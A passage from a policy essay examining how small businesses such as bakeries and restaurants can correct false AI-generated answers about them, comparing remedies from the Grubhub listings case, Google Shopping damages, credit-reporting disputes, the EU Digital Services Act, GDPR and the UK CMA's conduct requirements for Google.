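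Grubhub was more careful with large chains that had objected. One employee advised against adding Texas Roadhouse, a steakhouse chain, because it had sent a legal demand, and asked whether some other chains had "cooled off" enough to go back on the app. Thousands of unaffiliated restaurants also sent legal demands, complaining that their repeated requests to be removed had failed.

The settlement required Grubhub to remove all unaffiliated restaurants immediately and to add no more without permission, according to the Illinois Attorney General. This shifted the burden to Grubhub, since restaurants should no longer have to check the site for listings they never wanted. But the settlement came about five years after the practice began, and it did not compensate the restaurants. Of the $25 million that Grubhub paid, $24.8 million went to consumers and $200,000 to the state. Even if restaurants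 had received all of it, they would have gotten only about $77 per listing, based on the peak number of listings.

### What California's law left out

California acted sooner. The California Legislature's *Fair Food Delivery Act of 2020* (2020) prohibits a delivery platform from arranging delivery of a restaurant's food unless the restaurant has expressly agreed. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2149 (Gonzalez)* (2020), an analysis for legislators, suggests that a one-line email could count as express agreement.

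An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped platforms from posting a restaurant's menu or using its name and image without written consent. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected on grounds of free speech, copyright and trademark law, and the bill's author removed that provision. The objection is serious because newspaper critics and food bloggers also describe menus without permission. Without that provision, the law governs what a platform does with an order but not what it tells people about the restaurant, so it would not cover a website that displayed last year's menu and took no orders.

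Trade groups for internet companies argued that the law would hurt the restaurants it was meant to help. They said family restaurants that liked the free exposure would disappear from the apps until they signed an agreement, during a pandemic that had closed their dining rooms. The California Senate Judiciary Committee was not persuaded, because platforms had months to ask for consent before the law took effect in January 2021. But an owner who ignored an email from an unfamiliar company would still disappear from the app, and the busiest owners were probably the most likely to ignore it.

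There is little evidence on whether the law worked. The FTC reports that unaffiliated restaurants made up between 20% and 53% of Grubhub's listings from 2019 to 2022, but it gives only national figures, which can't show what changed in California. State legislators, at least, seem to have found the approach useful. By 2025 they had expanded the protections for consumers, restaurants and delivery workers many times, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 578 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

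Restaurants had less success against Google. In 2019 it added an "order online" button to its results for restaurants, which led to delivery services such as DoorDash and Postmates. Google gave restaurants a way to turn the button off several months later, but an owner who doesn't want it has to notice it and switch it off. MediaPost's *Judge Sides With Google In Battle Over 'Order Online' Button* reports that a federal judge dismissed a suit over the button by an operator of Lime Fresh Mexican Grill restaurants.

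### An opt-out from copied reviews

Google's dispute with the review site Yelp was over where accurate information appeared. Google allegedly copied reviews and star ratings from Yelp and similar sites into its own local and shopping pages. People could then read a Yelp review without visiting Yelp, much as they can now read a bakery's hours without visiting its website.

In January 2013 the FTC announced that Google had promised to let websites keep their content out of its specialized pages and still appear in the ordinary results. Before that, a site that objected to Google copying its content risked losing its search visitors. The opt-out covered Google's shopping, flight and hotel pages as well as the special results for local searches, according to Fortune (2017).

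Google made the promise in a letter, which the FTC could not enforce with penalties as it could a formal order. Rosch (2013), an FTC commissioner, thought the copying broke no competition law, but he objected that without such an order Google could start again at any time and pay no penalty.

The first public test came in 2017. Yelp, which had opted out, searched Google's local results for an hour, counted 385,888 images posted by Yelp users, and asked the FTC to reopen the case, according to Business Insider's *Read Yelp's full letter to the FTC*. The count is Yelp's own, but it shows that Yelp was doing the monitoring. Yelp had the staff and software to collect hundreds of thousands of examples in an hour, which a small website could not have done.

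The promise expired that December. In *2012 Voluntary Commitments*, a letter from Google to the FTC, Lawrence (2017) said the company would keep the opt-out as its own policy. After that, websites could opt out only because Google chose to let them.

The opt-out was also available only to the website, not to the business it described. Yelp could keep its review of a bakery out of Google's local results, whether or not the baker wanted it there. A baker who objected to the review could not use the form to exclude it, because the form covered only pages on the baker's own site.

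### Google Shopping and the rivals' lost visitors

The European Union's case against Google concerned comparison shopping services, websites that list different shops' prices for the same product. The *Judgment of the General Court* explains that these sites sell nothing themselves. They depended on visitors, many of whom came from Google, which ran a competing service.

In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for favouring its own service on the results page and ordered it to stop, according to the law firm Shearman & Sterling. The General Court upheld the fine in 2021, and the EU's highest court rejected Google's final appeal in September 2024. The money went into the EU budget, so rivals that wanted compensation had to file their own lawsuits.

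To comply, Google chose to let rival services bid against its own for advertising space in the box of product pictures at the top of the page. Google's *Supporting a dynamic online shopping industry in Europe* presents this as a success, citing more than 700 groups of comparison services placing ads and receiving billions of clicks.

Hoppner (2020), in *Google's (Non-) Compliance with the EU Shopping Decision*, reached the opposite conclusion using data from 25 comparison services. The services' free traffic from Google had not risen, although online shopping had grown, and their visitors were less likely to buy. Their profits from bidding stayed low because auction prices were rising. An analysis of 10.5 billion clicks found that less than 1% of the traffic through Google's shopping box went to rival comparison sites, according to Competition Policy International's *EU Rivals Accuse Google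 Shopping Of Not Playing Fair*.

Both sets of figures can be right, because they measure different things. When a comparison service places an ad in the box, a click on the product normally takes the shopper straight to the shop's website. Google counts that as a click won by the comparison service. But fewer than ten of every 1,000 clicks in the box took the shopper to a comparison website, where the service could have shown other offers and perhaps gained a regular visitor. The remedy let rivals place ads for shops, which is a different business from the one they had lost.

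MediaPost reports that most of the participating services were marketing agencies that compared prices in name only, many of them founded after the fine. Google's count of 700 is therefore weak evidence that price comparison recovered. The critics have an interest too, since Hoppner is a partner at Hausfeld, a law firm that acts against Google, and the 25 services that supplied the data wanted a stricter remedy. A Commission official who had led the investigation said he saw "the remedy working", though the European consumer organization BEUC had doubts, according to Shearman & Sterling.

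Google's redesign of its results page also can't explain all of the rivals' losses. Kelkoo, a comparison service, told reporters that its revenue from general search traffic fell 62% in 2017 to €2.3 million, according to Search Engine Land's *Google EU shopping rivals complain antitrust remedies aren't working*. That implies about €6 million in 2016. Google made the change only in late September 2017, so it can't account for most of the fall. Shoppers may also have been going directly to Amazon. Nobody can observe how the rivals would have done if Google had treated them equally from the start.

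Nine years after the fine, comparison services have begun to win compensation from Google. On 1 July 2026 a Stockholm court ordered Google to pay €1.7 billion to PriceRunner, a comparison service owned by the payments company Klarna, according to Euronews' *Google ordered to pay Klarna €1.7 billion over search abuse* (2026). The court found that Google had harmed PriceRunner by unlawfully favouring its own service for many years, according to Digital Journal's *Swedish court orders Google pay nearly $2 bn for favouring its* (2026). Google is also paying about €17 million to Heureka, another comparison service, and will not appeal, according to Dobler's *Google zahlt Preisvergleich Heureka Schadensersatz* (2026).

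Google settled another comparison service's claim in London in July, and Kelkoo is still pursuing its own there. Kelkoo told the tribunal that a recent €460 million fine on Google under the EU's digital markets rules supports its case, according to Law360's *Kelkoo Says Google's EU Fine Supports UK Damages Claim*.

These payments are the clearest example in these disputes of a platform paying the firms it harmed. But the recipients had years of traffic data and lawyers who would work on the case for a decade, which a shop with one employee that lost visitors over the same period would not have.

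### What carries over to AI answers

A bakery described by an answer engine has about as much control as a restaurant on Grubhub had. It did not agree to appear and has no contract, so the operator owes it no standard of service. If the baker complains, one of the operator's employees has to spend time on someone who pays nothing. That helps explain why the Serbian Crown got so little response from Google in 2012, and why the publishers in the Munich case waited 22 days to be asked a question.

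The platforms' alternatives to a free correction are perhaps the more useful warning. Grubhub's sales staff offered a contract, and the rival shopping services could bid for ads. The locksmiths said ads were the only way to be seen. Google asked the Serbian Crown only to accept its terms, but accepting terms can matter later, as Jeffery Battle found when Microsoft's terms sent his case to private arbitration. A platform that earns money when firms try to escape a problem has less reason to solve it. Reporting a wrong AI Overview is free, so there is no sign yet of operators selling corrections, but a firm that buys an ad to contradict a false answer is already paying in a similar way.

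Grubhub's executives chose to add the unaffiliated listings because each one made the app more attractive to diners, whereas an AI error, such as the wrong closing time for a bakery, is not deliberate. A ban therefore works better against Grubhub's conduct than against AI errors, since a company can stop doing something deliberate on the day it signs a settlement. AI services that place orders are closer to Grubhub. An assistant that sent pizza orders to many restaurants and arranged delivery might fit California's definition of a delivery platform, but one that only described the pizzas would not.

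The question of who wrote the false information favours the firm more than it did in the older cases. The fake locksmiths wrote their own false addresses, so the search companies could blame them. When an answer engine invents a price, its operator cannot blame a third party.

AI answers vary, which makes errors harder for a firm to find and prove. Everyone who opened the Serbian Crown's listing saw the same hours, so the firm could find the error by looking once and prove it with a screenshot. Catching an AI answer that is wrong one time in five takes about 14 queries for each question on each engine. The $9 a year that would have protected the Serbian Crown would not pay for much of this checking.

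The locksmiths argued for the first time on appeal that the search engines moved a fake firm's pin according to the searcher's location, so that the firm always seemed nearby. The D.C. Circuit refused to consider the claim because it was not in the amended complaint under review. A firm suing over an AI answer would need to describe in its complaint how the answer varies between searchers, and to collect examples from more than one of them.

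Variation also limits what a regulator can order. Grubhub knew which restaurants had signed a contract, so it could find every unaffiliated listing in its records and delete it. An answer engine generates false statements when someone asks a question, so its operator has no list of them to delete.

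## Remedies that require errors to be corrected

An answer engine describes a bakery to potential customers much as a credit bureau describes a borrower to lenders. The borrower isn't the bureau's customer, but may lose a loan if the description is wrong. US law has required bureaus to correct their errors since the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, so there are decades of experience with this kind of remedy. It works fairly well once an error is found, but borrowers usually have to find it themselves.

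### What credit bureaus have to do

The Act requires a bureau to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy". In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because a report from TransUnion, one of the three national bureaus, listed him as a possible match with a name on a government list that includes terrorists and drug traffickers. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. A jury found that it had broken the Act, though the Supreme Court later limited which of the affected people could sue. An engine that compared towns as well as names might not have confused Anna Mae's in Ontario with its namesake in Illinois.

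Anyone who finds an error can dispute it for free. The bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete any entry that is wrong or that it cannot verify. It must also pass the dispute to whoever supplied the entry, often a bank, which must investigate too. If the person asks, the bureau sends a correction to lenders that recently received the old report.

The FTC tested how well this works and reported to Congress in 2012. Researchers reviewed 1,001 people's credit reports with them, and 26% of the people disputed at least one error that could affect their credit score. The bureaus changed at least one report for 21% of the whole group, or about four in five of those who disputed an error. For about 5%, the correction raised the score enough to put them in a better risk category. In a follow-up, the FTC contacted 121 people whose disputes had not fully succeeded.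 Of these, 84 still thought some of the information was wrong, and half of the 84 planned to give up.

The participants had someone to explain the reports to them, which most borrowers don't. The 26% is therefore the share who found errors with help, and presumably few would have found them unprompted.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal agency, still received roughly three million complaints in 2024, more than four-fifths of them about credit or consumer reporting. One person can complain several times, and credit repair companies encourage people to dispute entries, so the total doesn't measure how many errors there are. But it suggests that many people are still dissatisfied with the dispute process.

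The law gives borrowers some help finding errors in their credit reports. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the bureau, and the applicant can then get a free copy. The three national bureaus also offer everyone free weekly reports online. A bakery gets no such help with AI answers. A customer who reads that the shop has closed doesn't have to tell the baker, and the baker can't request a file because the engine composes its answer only when someone asks.

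The Act covers only reports about individuals, so it wouldn't protect the bakery from a credit bureau either. Greenmoss Builders had to rely on defamation law when Dun & Bradstreet falsely reported that the builder had filed for bankruptcy.

Because a bureau must delete whatever it cannot verify, it may also have to delete true entries. A borrower who really did miss payments can dispute the entry and hope that the bank doesn't reply in time. If answer engines had the same duty, a restaurant could dispute a food blogger's true account of undercooked chicken, and the engine would have to drop it if the blogger didn't reply in time.

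### Reporting an answer under EU law

The nearest European equivalent to a credit dispute is a notice under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online intermediaries. The text, reproduced in Better Regulation's *Article 16 Notice and action mechanisms*, requires hosting services to let "any individual or entity" report content they consider illegal. A bakery can do this without a lawyer. The service must confirm receipt and explain its decision without undue delay, but the law sets no deadline in days.

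For most errors about small firms, the main obstacle is the requirement that the content be illegal. A false accusation of fraud may qualify, but a wrong closing time usually breaks no law. A notice should also give the content's exact location, but an AI answer may have no web address and may never appear again in the same words.

It is also unclear whether Article 16 applies to AI answers. The article covers hosting services, which store information that their users provide. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, explain that the DSA never says whether search engines are hosting services. They argue that search engines are, and that ChatGPT is too, because it stores users' prompts and the custom versions of the chatbot that users create. But they accept that the model's own answers don't meet the definition, so even on their broad reading, the procedure may not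 cover the sentence about the bakery.

In its ruling on AI Overviews, the Munich court LG München I denied Google the DSA's protection for hosts because Google had done more than host other people's information. The ruling makes it easier for a firm to sue, but it also lets Google argue that the DSA's Article 16, which applies to hosts, doesn't cover its overviews.

OpenAI accepts these notices anyway. Its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers both ChatGPT and its search function, and defines notices as reports made under Article 16. So a firm can file a notice today but might have trouble enforcing its right to a decision.

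ChatGPT was designated a very large search engine in August 2026, so OpenAI must meet additional duties by January 2027. According to the European Commission, the company will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", including the spread of illegal content and harm to minors, fundamental rights and elections. An independent auditor will check its work every year, and fines can reach 6% of worldwide turnover, according to *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*, a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon.

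These duties concern patterns of harm across the whole service, so they don't give a baker a right to have one answer corrected. A trade association could argue that thousands of wrong prices threaten consumer protection, which the DSA counts among the fundamental rights at risk. But the Commission would not have to act, because the law gives it a "margin of discretion" over whether to open proceedings (Council of the EU, 2022). Google's search engine has had the same status since 2023, and the Munich publishers still did not get a quick reply.

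ChatGPT's designation under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) may also leave out some answers. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the designation is based on ChatGPT's ability to search the web, and that it is unsettled how far it covers answers written without a search. Those answers are more likely to give a business's old address.

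Access to data is perhaps the most useful part for small firms. Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that approved researchers will be able to request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, and that other researchers, including some at non-profits, get a right to the service's publicly accessible data. AlgorithmWatch is already using this route to study whether Google's overviews take visitors from news sites. A similar study of business information could give the first error rates based on the answers customers actually receive.

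### A right for people that few companies can use

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data about them corrected. The organization normally has to respond within one month, but can extend this by two more in complicated cases. This right suits AI errors better than Article 16 of the Digital Services Act does, because the information only has to be inaccurate, not illegal.

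But the regulation protects people, and it expressly excludes information about companies, including their names and contact details. A bakery that trades as a limited company therefore can't use it to correct its opening hours. A baker who runs an unincorporated shop under her own name may have a case, because facts about the shop can also be facts about her. The owner of a limited company could use it to correct a false claim about herself, such as a claim that she has a criminal conviction.

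Even people with a clear right to a correction may not get one. In 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian regulator that ChatGPT gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could block information about him but could not correct the date. Correction should be easier when an answer comes from a web search, because the operator can change which pages the engine uses.

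The right covers facts, not opinions, and it has exceptions for freedom of expression. A baker could use it to correct a false claim that she had lost her licence, but not a review that called her bread dry.

### What the engines' own forms offer

Most owners will start with the engines' own tools. The table gives the current terms from Google's *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews*, Google's page on how it gathers business information, OpenAI's guide to reporting content, OpenAI's *Report Content* and OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*.

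| Route | What the owner does | What the operator offers |
|---|---|---|
| Google, AI Overview | Clicks "Bad overview" and "Report a problem", then chooses a category and can add details | Uses feedback to improve overviews; promises no reply |
| Google, business listing | Edits the profile, suggests an edit, or flags the profile for removal | Gives no deadline |
| ChatGPT, inside the chat | Clicks the thumbs-down icon and chooses "Safety or Legal concern" | May review the report |
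| ChatGPT, web form | Explains why the content is illegal, naming the law if possible | Confirms receipt and aims to review "as quickly as possible" |

The buttons are free and take a minute or two to use, but the baker has to reproduce the error or ask the customer to report it. Google attaches the user's latest search and its results to the report, so the baker doesn't need to take a screenshot if the wrong answer comes up again.

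The forms also include no questions about the correct closing time or where to check it, which a baker could most easily answer. OpenAI's web form includes a question about which law the answer broke. According to Search Engine Land, Google said in 2024 that it doesn't simply "fix" overviews one query at a time but makes changes that improve many answers at once. That makes sense for a company with billions of users, but a baker with one wrong answer may wait a long time for a general improvement to correct it.

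Little is known about how often reports of errors succeed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, tested reporting with harmful content such as extreme diet advice, and described the test in *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports* (2025). Reports about business facts may get a different response, but there is no obvious reason a wrong price would get more attention than dangerous advice.

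For correcting simple facts, a Google Business Profile is probably the best tool an owner has. It has become the main source of business data for Gemini, Search and Maps, according to PPC Land's *Google AI Overview forces Anna Mae's bakery to deny fake July 31*. It may influence ChatGPT too. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Gains Local Knowledge Panels* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a marketer found that changing a web address in his Google profile changed it at once in ChatGPT's new panels about local businesses. But the article also shows a panel with an old address for its writer's own company.

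Owners don't fully control their profiles. Google combines what they enter with web pages, licensed data and user contributions. It also checks facts itself, and Search Engine Roundtable's *Google May Call, Text or WhatsApp To Confirm Business Details* (2026) quotes an email telling owners to expect automated messages at their verified number. These messages may help owners who forgot to update details such as holiday hours.

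Marqii's *How to Turn Off Google AI Assistant for Your Google Business Profile* warns that automatic updates can conflict with what the owner has entered. It recommends switching them off and then checking again, because the settings sometimes switch back on. Marqii manages restaurant listings, so it has a commercial reason to prefer its own updates. Still, a correction tool is less useful to an owner who has to monitor it too.

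### A deadline, a human reply and a record

A better complaint procedure would cost the engines little. In the worked example, an engine misdescribes 1,000 of 10,000 firms, and each misdescribed firm loses $1,000 over the year. Suppose one in five of these firms learns of the error and complains after losing $500, and a ten-day deadline for corrections saves it the other $500. If an employee spends 15 minutes on each of the 200 complaints, at $23 an hour, the engine pays $1,150 and the firms save $100,000. Even if nine in ten complaints were baseless, reviewing all 2,000 would cost only $11,500.

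That is a very good return, but the firms would still lose $900,000, mostly because 800 of them never complained. A deadline reduces the cost of correcting errors but not the cost of monitoring for them.

A very small firm could use such a procedure if the form asked three plain questions: what the answer said, what is true, and how the engine can check. Someone with the power to change the answer should reply. OpenAI's contact point for EU users is an AI chat window, though the company also lists a telephone number. With a reference number, the owner would also know that someone had received the complaint. Anna Mae's owner had no way to tell.

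An employee with 15 minutes and a deadline may delete whatever a firm complains about, so the procedure's default should depend on the type of claim. If the bakery says it closes at two and the engine can't check in time, the engine should display the bakery's time, since a baker has little to gain by lying. If a restaurant disputes a report of food poisoning, the engine should keep the report while it investigates, as long as a real source supports it, and could add that the restaurant denies it.

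The DSA has some protection against false notices. *Notice and Action Mechanisms in the DSA* (2024), a guide by the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that platforms can act against people who misuse the system and that users can challenge restrictions on their content. These protections may not help a food blogger, because she may never learn that an engine has stopped using her review. OpenAI says it may filter domains that people report, to keep ChatGPT from relying on unreliable sources. One restaurant's complaint could then stop ChatGPT from using her reviews of every other restaurant. OpenAI could reduce this risk by telling her about the complaint and letting her reply.

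Complaints would be easier to judge if the engine kept a copy of each answer about a firm, with its date and sources. In the example, customers ask 200 questions a year about each of the 10,000 firms. At 5 kilobytes each, those two million answers would take up 10 gigabytes, which costs about 20 cents a month to store at 2 cents per gigabyte. The firm would no longer need a screenshot, and the engine could count the people who had received the false answer. It could also send them a correction, as credit bureaus do for lenders, so fewer confused customers would turn up at the counter.

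The main drawback of keeping copies of conversations is the risk to users' privacy. Someone who asks whether a clinic treats addiction doesn't want the clinic to read the conversation. Lorente and Gardhouse note that ChatGPT keeps even temporary chats for 30 days, so the operator already holds some of this text. But it should show firms only the disputed sentence and its sources. Otherwise a restaurant could use the records to find out which bloggers criticize it and put pressure on them.

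### Using the firm's own data and checking the answer

Engines could prevent some errors before a firm has to complain by giving priority to opening hours, prices and telephone numbers that the firm has confirmed. An engine that did this would no longer take the price of a loaf from the old food blog. The owner would spend a few minutes updating the facts after each change, and the engine would pay to verify who the owner is. This is little work even for a one-person firm, especially if it can publish the facts once in a format that every engine reads. Updating a separate profile for each engine would bring back some of the burden.

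Google already lets owners change their hours and contact details by chatting with Gemini, which helps people who find forms difficult. But someone has to claim the business's profile first. Owners of unclaimed profiles would get no priority, and they probably run many of the least documented firms, where errors are most likely.

A firm's word is the best evidence of its hours, because it sets them, but it shouldn't get priority on subjects such as whether its kitchen is clean. If a restaurant could overrule a health inspector's report, it could easily hide the truth. A smaller danger, suggested by the Serbian Crown's dispute over its altered hours, is that an impostor could pose as the firm. The engine should therefore confirm important changes, such as a permanent closure, by contacting the owner.

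Automatically comparing the answer with its sources requires even less from the firm. The engine pays for the check, and the bakery benefits without knowing about it. In the worked example, a $2 check per firm removed 80% of the errors. LG München I criticized Google for not making this comparison even after the publishers had complained. The court also rejected the idea that such a duty would threaten search itself, since people can still navigate the internet with ordinary links.

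The check would also have to compare the answer with the price the bakery had confirmed, or it would miss an outdated price that the engine copied correctly from a blog. It could also remove too much. Xu and colleagues found far more unsupported claims than contradicted ones in AI Overviews, and an engine that deleted every unsupported sentence would lose many true ones, including some fair criticism. The engine could instead delete only the contradicted claims and look for another source for the unsupported ones.

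### Alerts and shared monitoring

An engine can find rare errors with much less effort than an owner can. An owner may need dozens of queries to find a wrong closing time that appears in 5% of answers, whereas the engine could compare every answer with the confirmed hours and detect the first mistake.

Google could correct the answer at once, or alert the owner if it wasn't sure which time was right. It already contacts firms to check their hours, prices and stock, according to its help page on calls to businesses, so it has much of the equipment. In those calls, Google asks the firm for facts but doesn't tell it what an overview has claimed. An alert would include the claim, and a baker could reply within seconds to a text message such as "Some customers are being told that you have closed permanently. Is this right?"

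Alerts would have to be rare, because the wording of AI answers changes constantly and an owner who gets ten messages a week will stop reading them. Limiting alerts to closures, hours, prices and contact details would help. It would also avoid alerting firms to every mention of a bad review, since some would use those alerts to complain about every critic. Scammers might imitate the alerts to collect passwords, so replying should never require the owner to log in through a link. An engine that charged for alerts would earn more from firms the less they could trust its answers.

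Trade associations could start monitoring without waiting for the engines. Suppose an association of 1,000 bakeries checks three facts about each member on three engines, five times each, every three months. At the 8 cents per answer that Ibrahim and Zaki paid, this costs $14.40 per member a year. A half-time employee who runs the software and reports the errors adds about $23 per member, bringing the total to roughly $37. In the worked example, an owner working alone would pay $300. The expected loss there is $100 per firm, so the shared service pays for itself if it prevents a little over a third of that loss.

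Sharing checks through an association saves less on queries than on staff, because each bakery needs its own queries. Five queries have a 97% chance of catching an error that appears in half of all answers, but only a 23% chance of catching an error that appears in 5% of answers. The automated queries also miss AI Overviews, which the association would have to collect some other way. The smallest bakeries may not belong to an association, so a city or chamber of commerce might have to pay for their checks.

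An association can also complain more effectively than one baker, because it can show an engine's operator that the same mistake affects 80 members. The DSA lets national regulators certify expert organizations as "trusted flaggers", and online platforms must give priority to their notices about illegal content. That rule may not cover search engines or ordinary factual errors, but engine operators could adopt something similar voluntarily. The association would need to check its members' complaints before passing them on, but it has a reason to be lenient because those members pay its fees. Publishing each complaint and its outcome, and suspending an association's priority after repeated false reports, would make it riskier to use the arrangement against an honest critic.

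## Remedies based on consent, opt-outs and competition law

An opt-out lets a bakery keep its own web page out of AI answers, but the AI engine can still describe the bakery using a food blogger's review. Most opt-outs and competition cases arose from disputes between Google and news publishers, who want visitors to their sites or payment for their articles. A baker mainly wants customers to get the right opening hours, and few of these measures would help with that.

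### Why leaving is a weak threat

A newspaper can bargain by threatening to withdraw. If an engine loses exclusive stories, its answers get worse, and it may pay to get the stories back. A bakery has much less to bargain with. In the earlier example, an engine earned $5 a year from questions about one bakery, while the bakery made $50 of profit from being mentioned. The engine would pay at most $5 to keep the bakery's page, and probably less, since it could use other sources or recommend another shop.

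Bakeries would have more power if they all withdrew from AI answers together, but each has a reason to stay. Suppose AI answers send ten customers a year to each of a town's ten bakeries. If nine withdraw, the tenth could get most of the 100 customers.

A site that opts out of Google's AI answers could also lose its ordinary search visitors. According to heise's *EU opens proceedings against Google*, sites in December 2025 had to either admit all of Google's crawlers, the programs that read web pages, or block them all and disappear from Google's search results.

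Newer controls let a site opt out of AI answers while staying in ordinary search, but they cover only the site's own pages, not everything AI answers include about the business. If the owner of Anna Mae's in Ontario had withdrawn her site from AI Overviews, Google would have had one fewer source for distinguishing the restaurant from its namesake in Illinois.

An opt-out can occasionally improve accuracy. A restaurant that keeps last year's Christmas menu online could withhold that page so that no AI overview quotes the old prices. But the owner could also delete the menu or put the year at the top, which would work for every engine at once. A right to control what engines write from other people's pages would do more for the restaurant, but it would also let the owner suppress an honest bad review.

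### The UK's opt-out from AI search

In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for how Google treats the businesses that depend on it. The first of these rules, the *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), dates from 3 June 2026. It defines a publisher as anyone who makes content available on the web, so a bakery with a one-page site has the same rights as a newspaper. It applies to AI answers that people in the UK see, wherever the publisher is.

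Under the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google must let publishers withhold content from AI training and from grounding, the use of retrieved pages to compose and check an answer. It must not rank a site lower in ordinary search results for opting out. It must also credit its sources clearly and accurately, and tell publishers how often their content appears in AI answers and how often people click on it. Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months to let publishers withhold individual pages.

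The opt-out has several gaps. Google doesn't have to remove content that its models have already learned, so an old address could still appear in an answer. It may also use open-source datasets that contain the withheld page. The rule covers content that Google collects by crawling the web, so it doesn't seem to cover a Business Profile or customer reviews on Google. The rule also binds only Google, so ChatGPT may still use a bakery's page after the bakery opts out.

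The new figures won't help much with monitoring either. A baker could learn that the bakery's page appeared in 300 AI answers last month, but not that 60 of those answers gave the wrong closing time.

The CMA's draft guidance would have had Google provide measures of how factual its AI answers are, but the final version requires only an explanation of how Google ensures and measures this. The regulator accepted that AI answers can't always be right, and it had seen no evidence that Google was less accurate than comparable services. It also worried that publishing figures for Google alone would put the company at a disadvantage. That is a fair objection to a rule for one company, but it wouldn't apply if every large engine had to publish the same figures. Without such figures, small firms have to rely mostly on tests by companies that sell monitoring or marketing.

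Some respondents, including the press regulator Impress and the owner of the Guardian newspaper, wanted a complaints process for publishers whose content Google credits wrongly. Others, including the ticket seller Trainline and Siinda, a trade association for local search and directory companies, wanted a way to tell Google why they were withholding content. None of these four is an association of shops or restaurants, though Siinda's members do business with many shops and restaurants.

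The regulator decided that a special complaints process would be too onerous, because Google might have to handle complaints from a significant share of the several billion websites in its index. It pointed instead to Google's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and the option of withdrawing the affected page. Withdrawal may work for a newspaper, since an overview can't easily misquote an article it doesn't use, but a bakery that withdraws its page removes the best source for its correct hours.

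The number of websites is also a poor guide to the number of complaints. At the earlier rate of 15 minutes, or $5.75, per complaint, a million complaints a year would cost $5.75 million, which Google could easily afford. Spam complaints would raise the cost, but Google could limit them by verifying who owns a site. Google must already explain how publishers can report wrong or missing credit. That would help a baker whose page was used without a link, but not necessarily one whose page is correctly linked in an answer that gives the wrong hours.

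Google argued that withholding individual pages would not fix systematic errors, because its AI generates a new answer each time. That is a good reason not to treat opt-outs as a way to correct errors, but it hardly justifies refusing publishers the choice.

Several respondents doubted that opting out was a realistic choice for publishers, given how prominent overviews are. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? wanted faster work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA expects the opt-out to strengthen publishers in negotiations over content, and says it will bring forward further measures if needed. *Feedback on Publisher Conduct Requirements on Google's general search services* (2026), an anonymous response, argued that the proposed rules did not deal with the risks, and compared Google to a highway that charges a toll on every search journey. A small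 shop's closest equivalent to that toll is the price of an ad.

SCiDA, an academic project on digital competition, described the problem as an asymmetry. Individual creators and businesses let Google crawl their pages in exchange for links, and Google then used the pages to build AI answers. This breaks the exchange for a newspaper, but a bakery may still get what it wanted if the answer is right and brings someone to the shop.

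### Fair ranking and complaints from 50 publishers

A second UK rule covers ranking, including within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Under the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act*, Google must not consider whether a publisher advertises, has opted out of AI features or has used its legal rights against Google. A plumber who stops buying ads should therefore not lose free visibility for doing so. The rule doesn't cover the ads themselves. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's *Fair ranking conduct requirement* (2026).

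Google must provide a way to complain about three things:

- a major ranking change that harms a UK market in a way Google did not intend
- a "manual action", such as a spam penalty that Google's staff impose on a site
- a manual decision to exclude a site from the search index.

A false closing time is none of these. The CMA's *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026) makes clear that a baker also cannot use the first route just because a change put a rival's page higher.

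If at least 50 different publishers complain about a change within 30 business days, Google must pass the complaints to the regulator. This threshold, which Google proposed, favours organized businesses, since a bakers' association could find 50 members with the same problem but a single baker would probably never know about the other 49. The original proposal would have required Google to investigate and publish a report where complaints pointed to serious harm in a market, but the CMA agreed with Google that the regulator was better placed to judge this.

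In the consultation, Siinda, Trainline and the airline easyJet were among those who suggested counting greater dependence on paid ads as a sign of harm. This measure would cover a locksmith who buys ads to replace lost free visits, but not one who buys an ad because an AI answer gave the wrong phone number.

The rule may slightly reduce monitoring costs. Google has to give 30 business days' notice of ranking changes that publishers can respond to, and 15 business days' notice of other significant changes that it can explain. An owner could use these dates to decide when to recheck Google's answers. Few bakers will read notices about ranking policy, but a trade association could send its members a one-line reminder.

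### The European investigation and the French complaints

The European Commission opened a competition investigation into Google's AI answers in December 2025. According to SCL's *European Commission investigates Google for using online content for AI purposes* (2025), the Commission is examining whether Google imposes unfair terms on publishers and creators, or puts rival AI developers at a disadvantage by giving itself access to content. European Interest's *Commission investigates Google for possible anticompetitive conduct in online content use* notes that such investigations have no legal deadline. The Commission decides what to pursue, but firms and associations can send it complaints and evidence.

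Five French associations complained to the EU about Google's AI Overviews in October 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*). They represent magazines, specialist and independent news sites, online services and digital marketing businesses. Google had launched its AI answers in France on 22 July. The associations' public statement raises concerns about visibility, traffic, business models and control over content, but not accuracy. It gives no traffic figures. The EU investigation was still open at the end of October, and could lead to binding changes or a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

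The Commission has also sent publishers a questionnaire asking whether they plan to use Google's new opt-out, to find out whether it solves the problem (The News International, *EU antitrust regulators Quiz Publishers on Google's AI search opt-out*, 2026). If most object to AI Overviews but say they can't afford to opt out, that would be good evidence of weak bargaining power. A French press association has instead asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for content in its AI answers (Stanciuc, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*, 2026).

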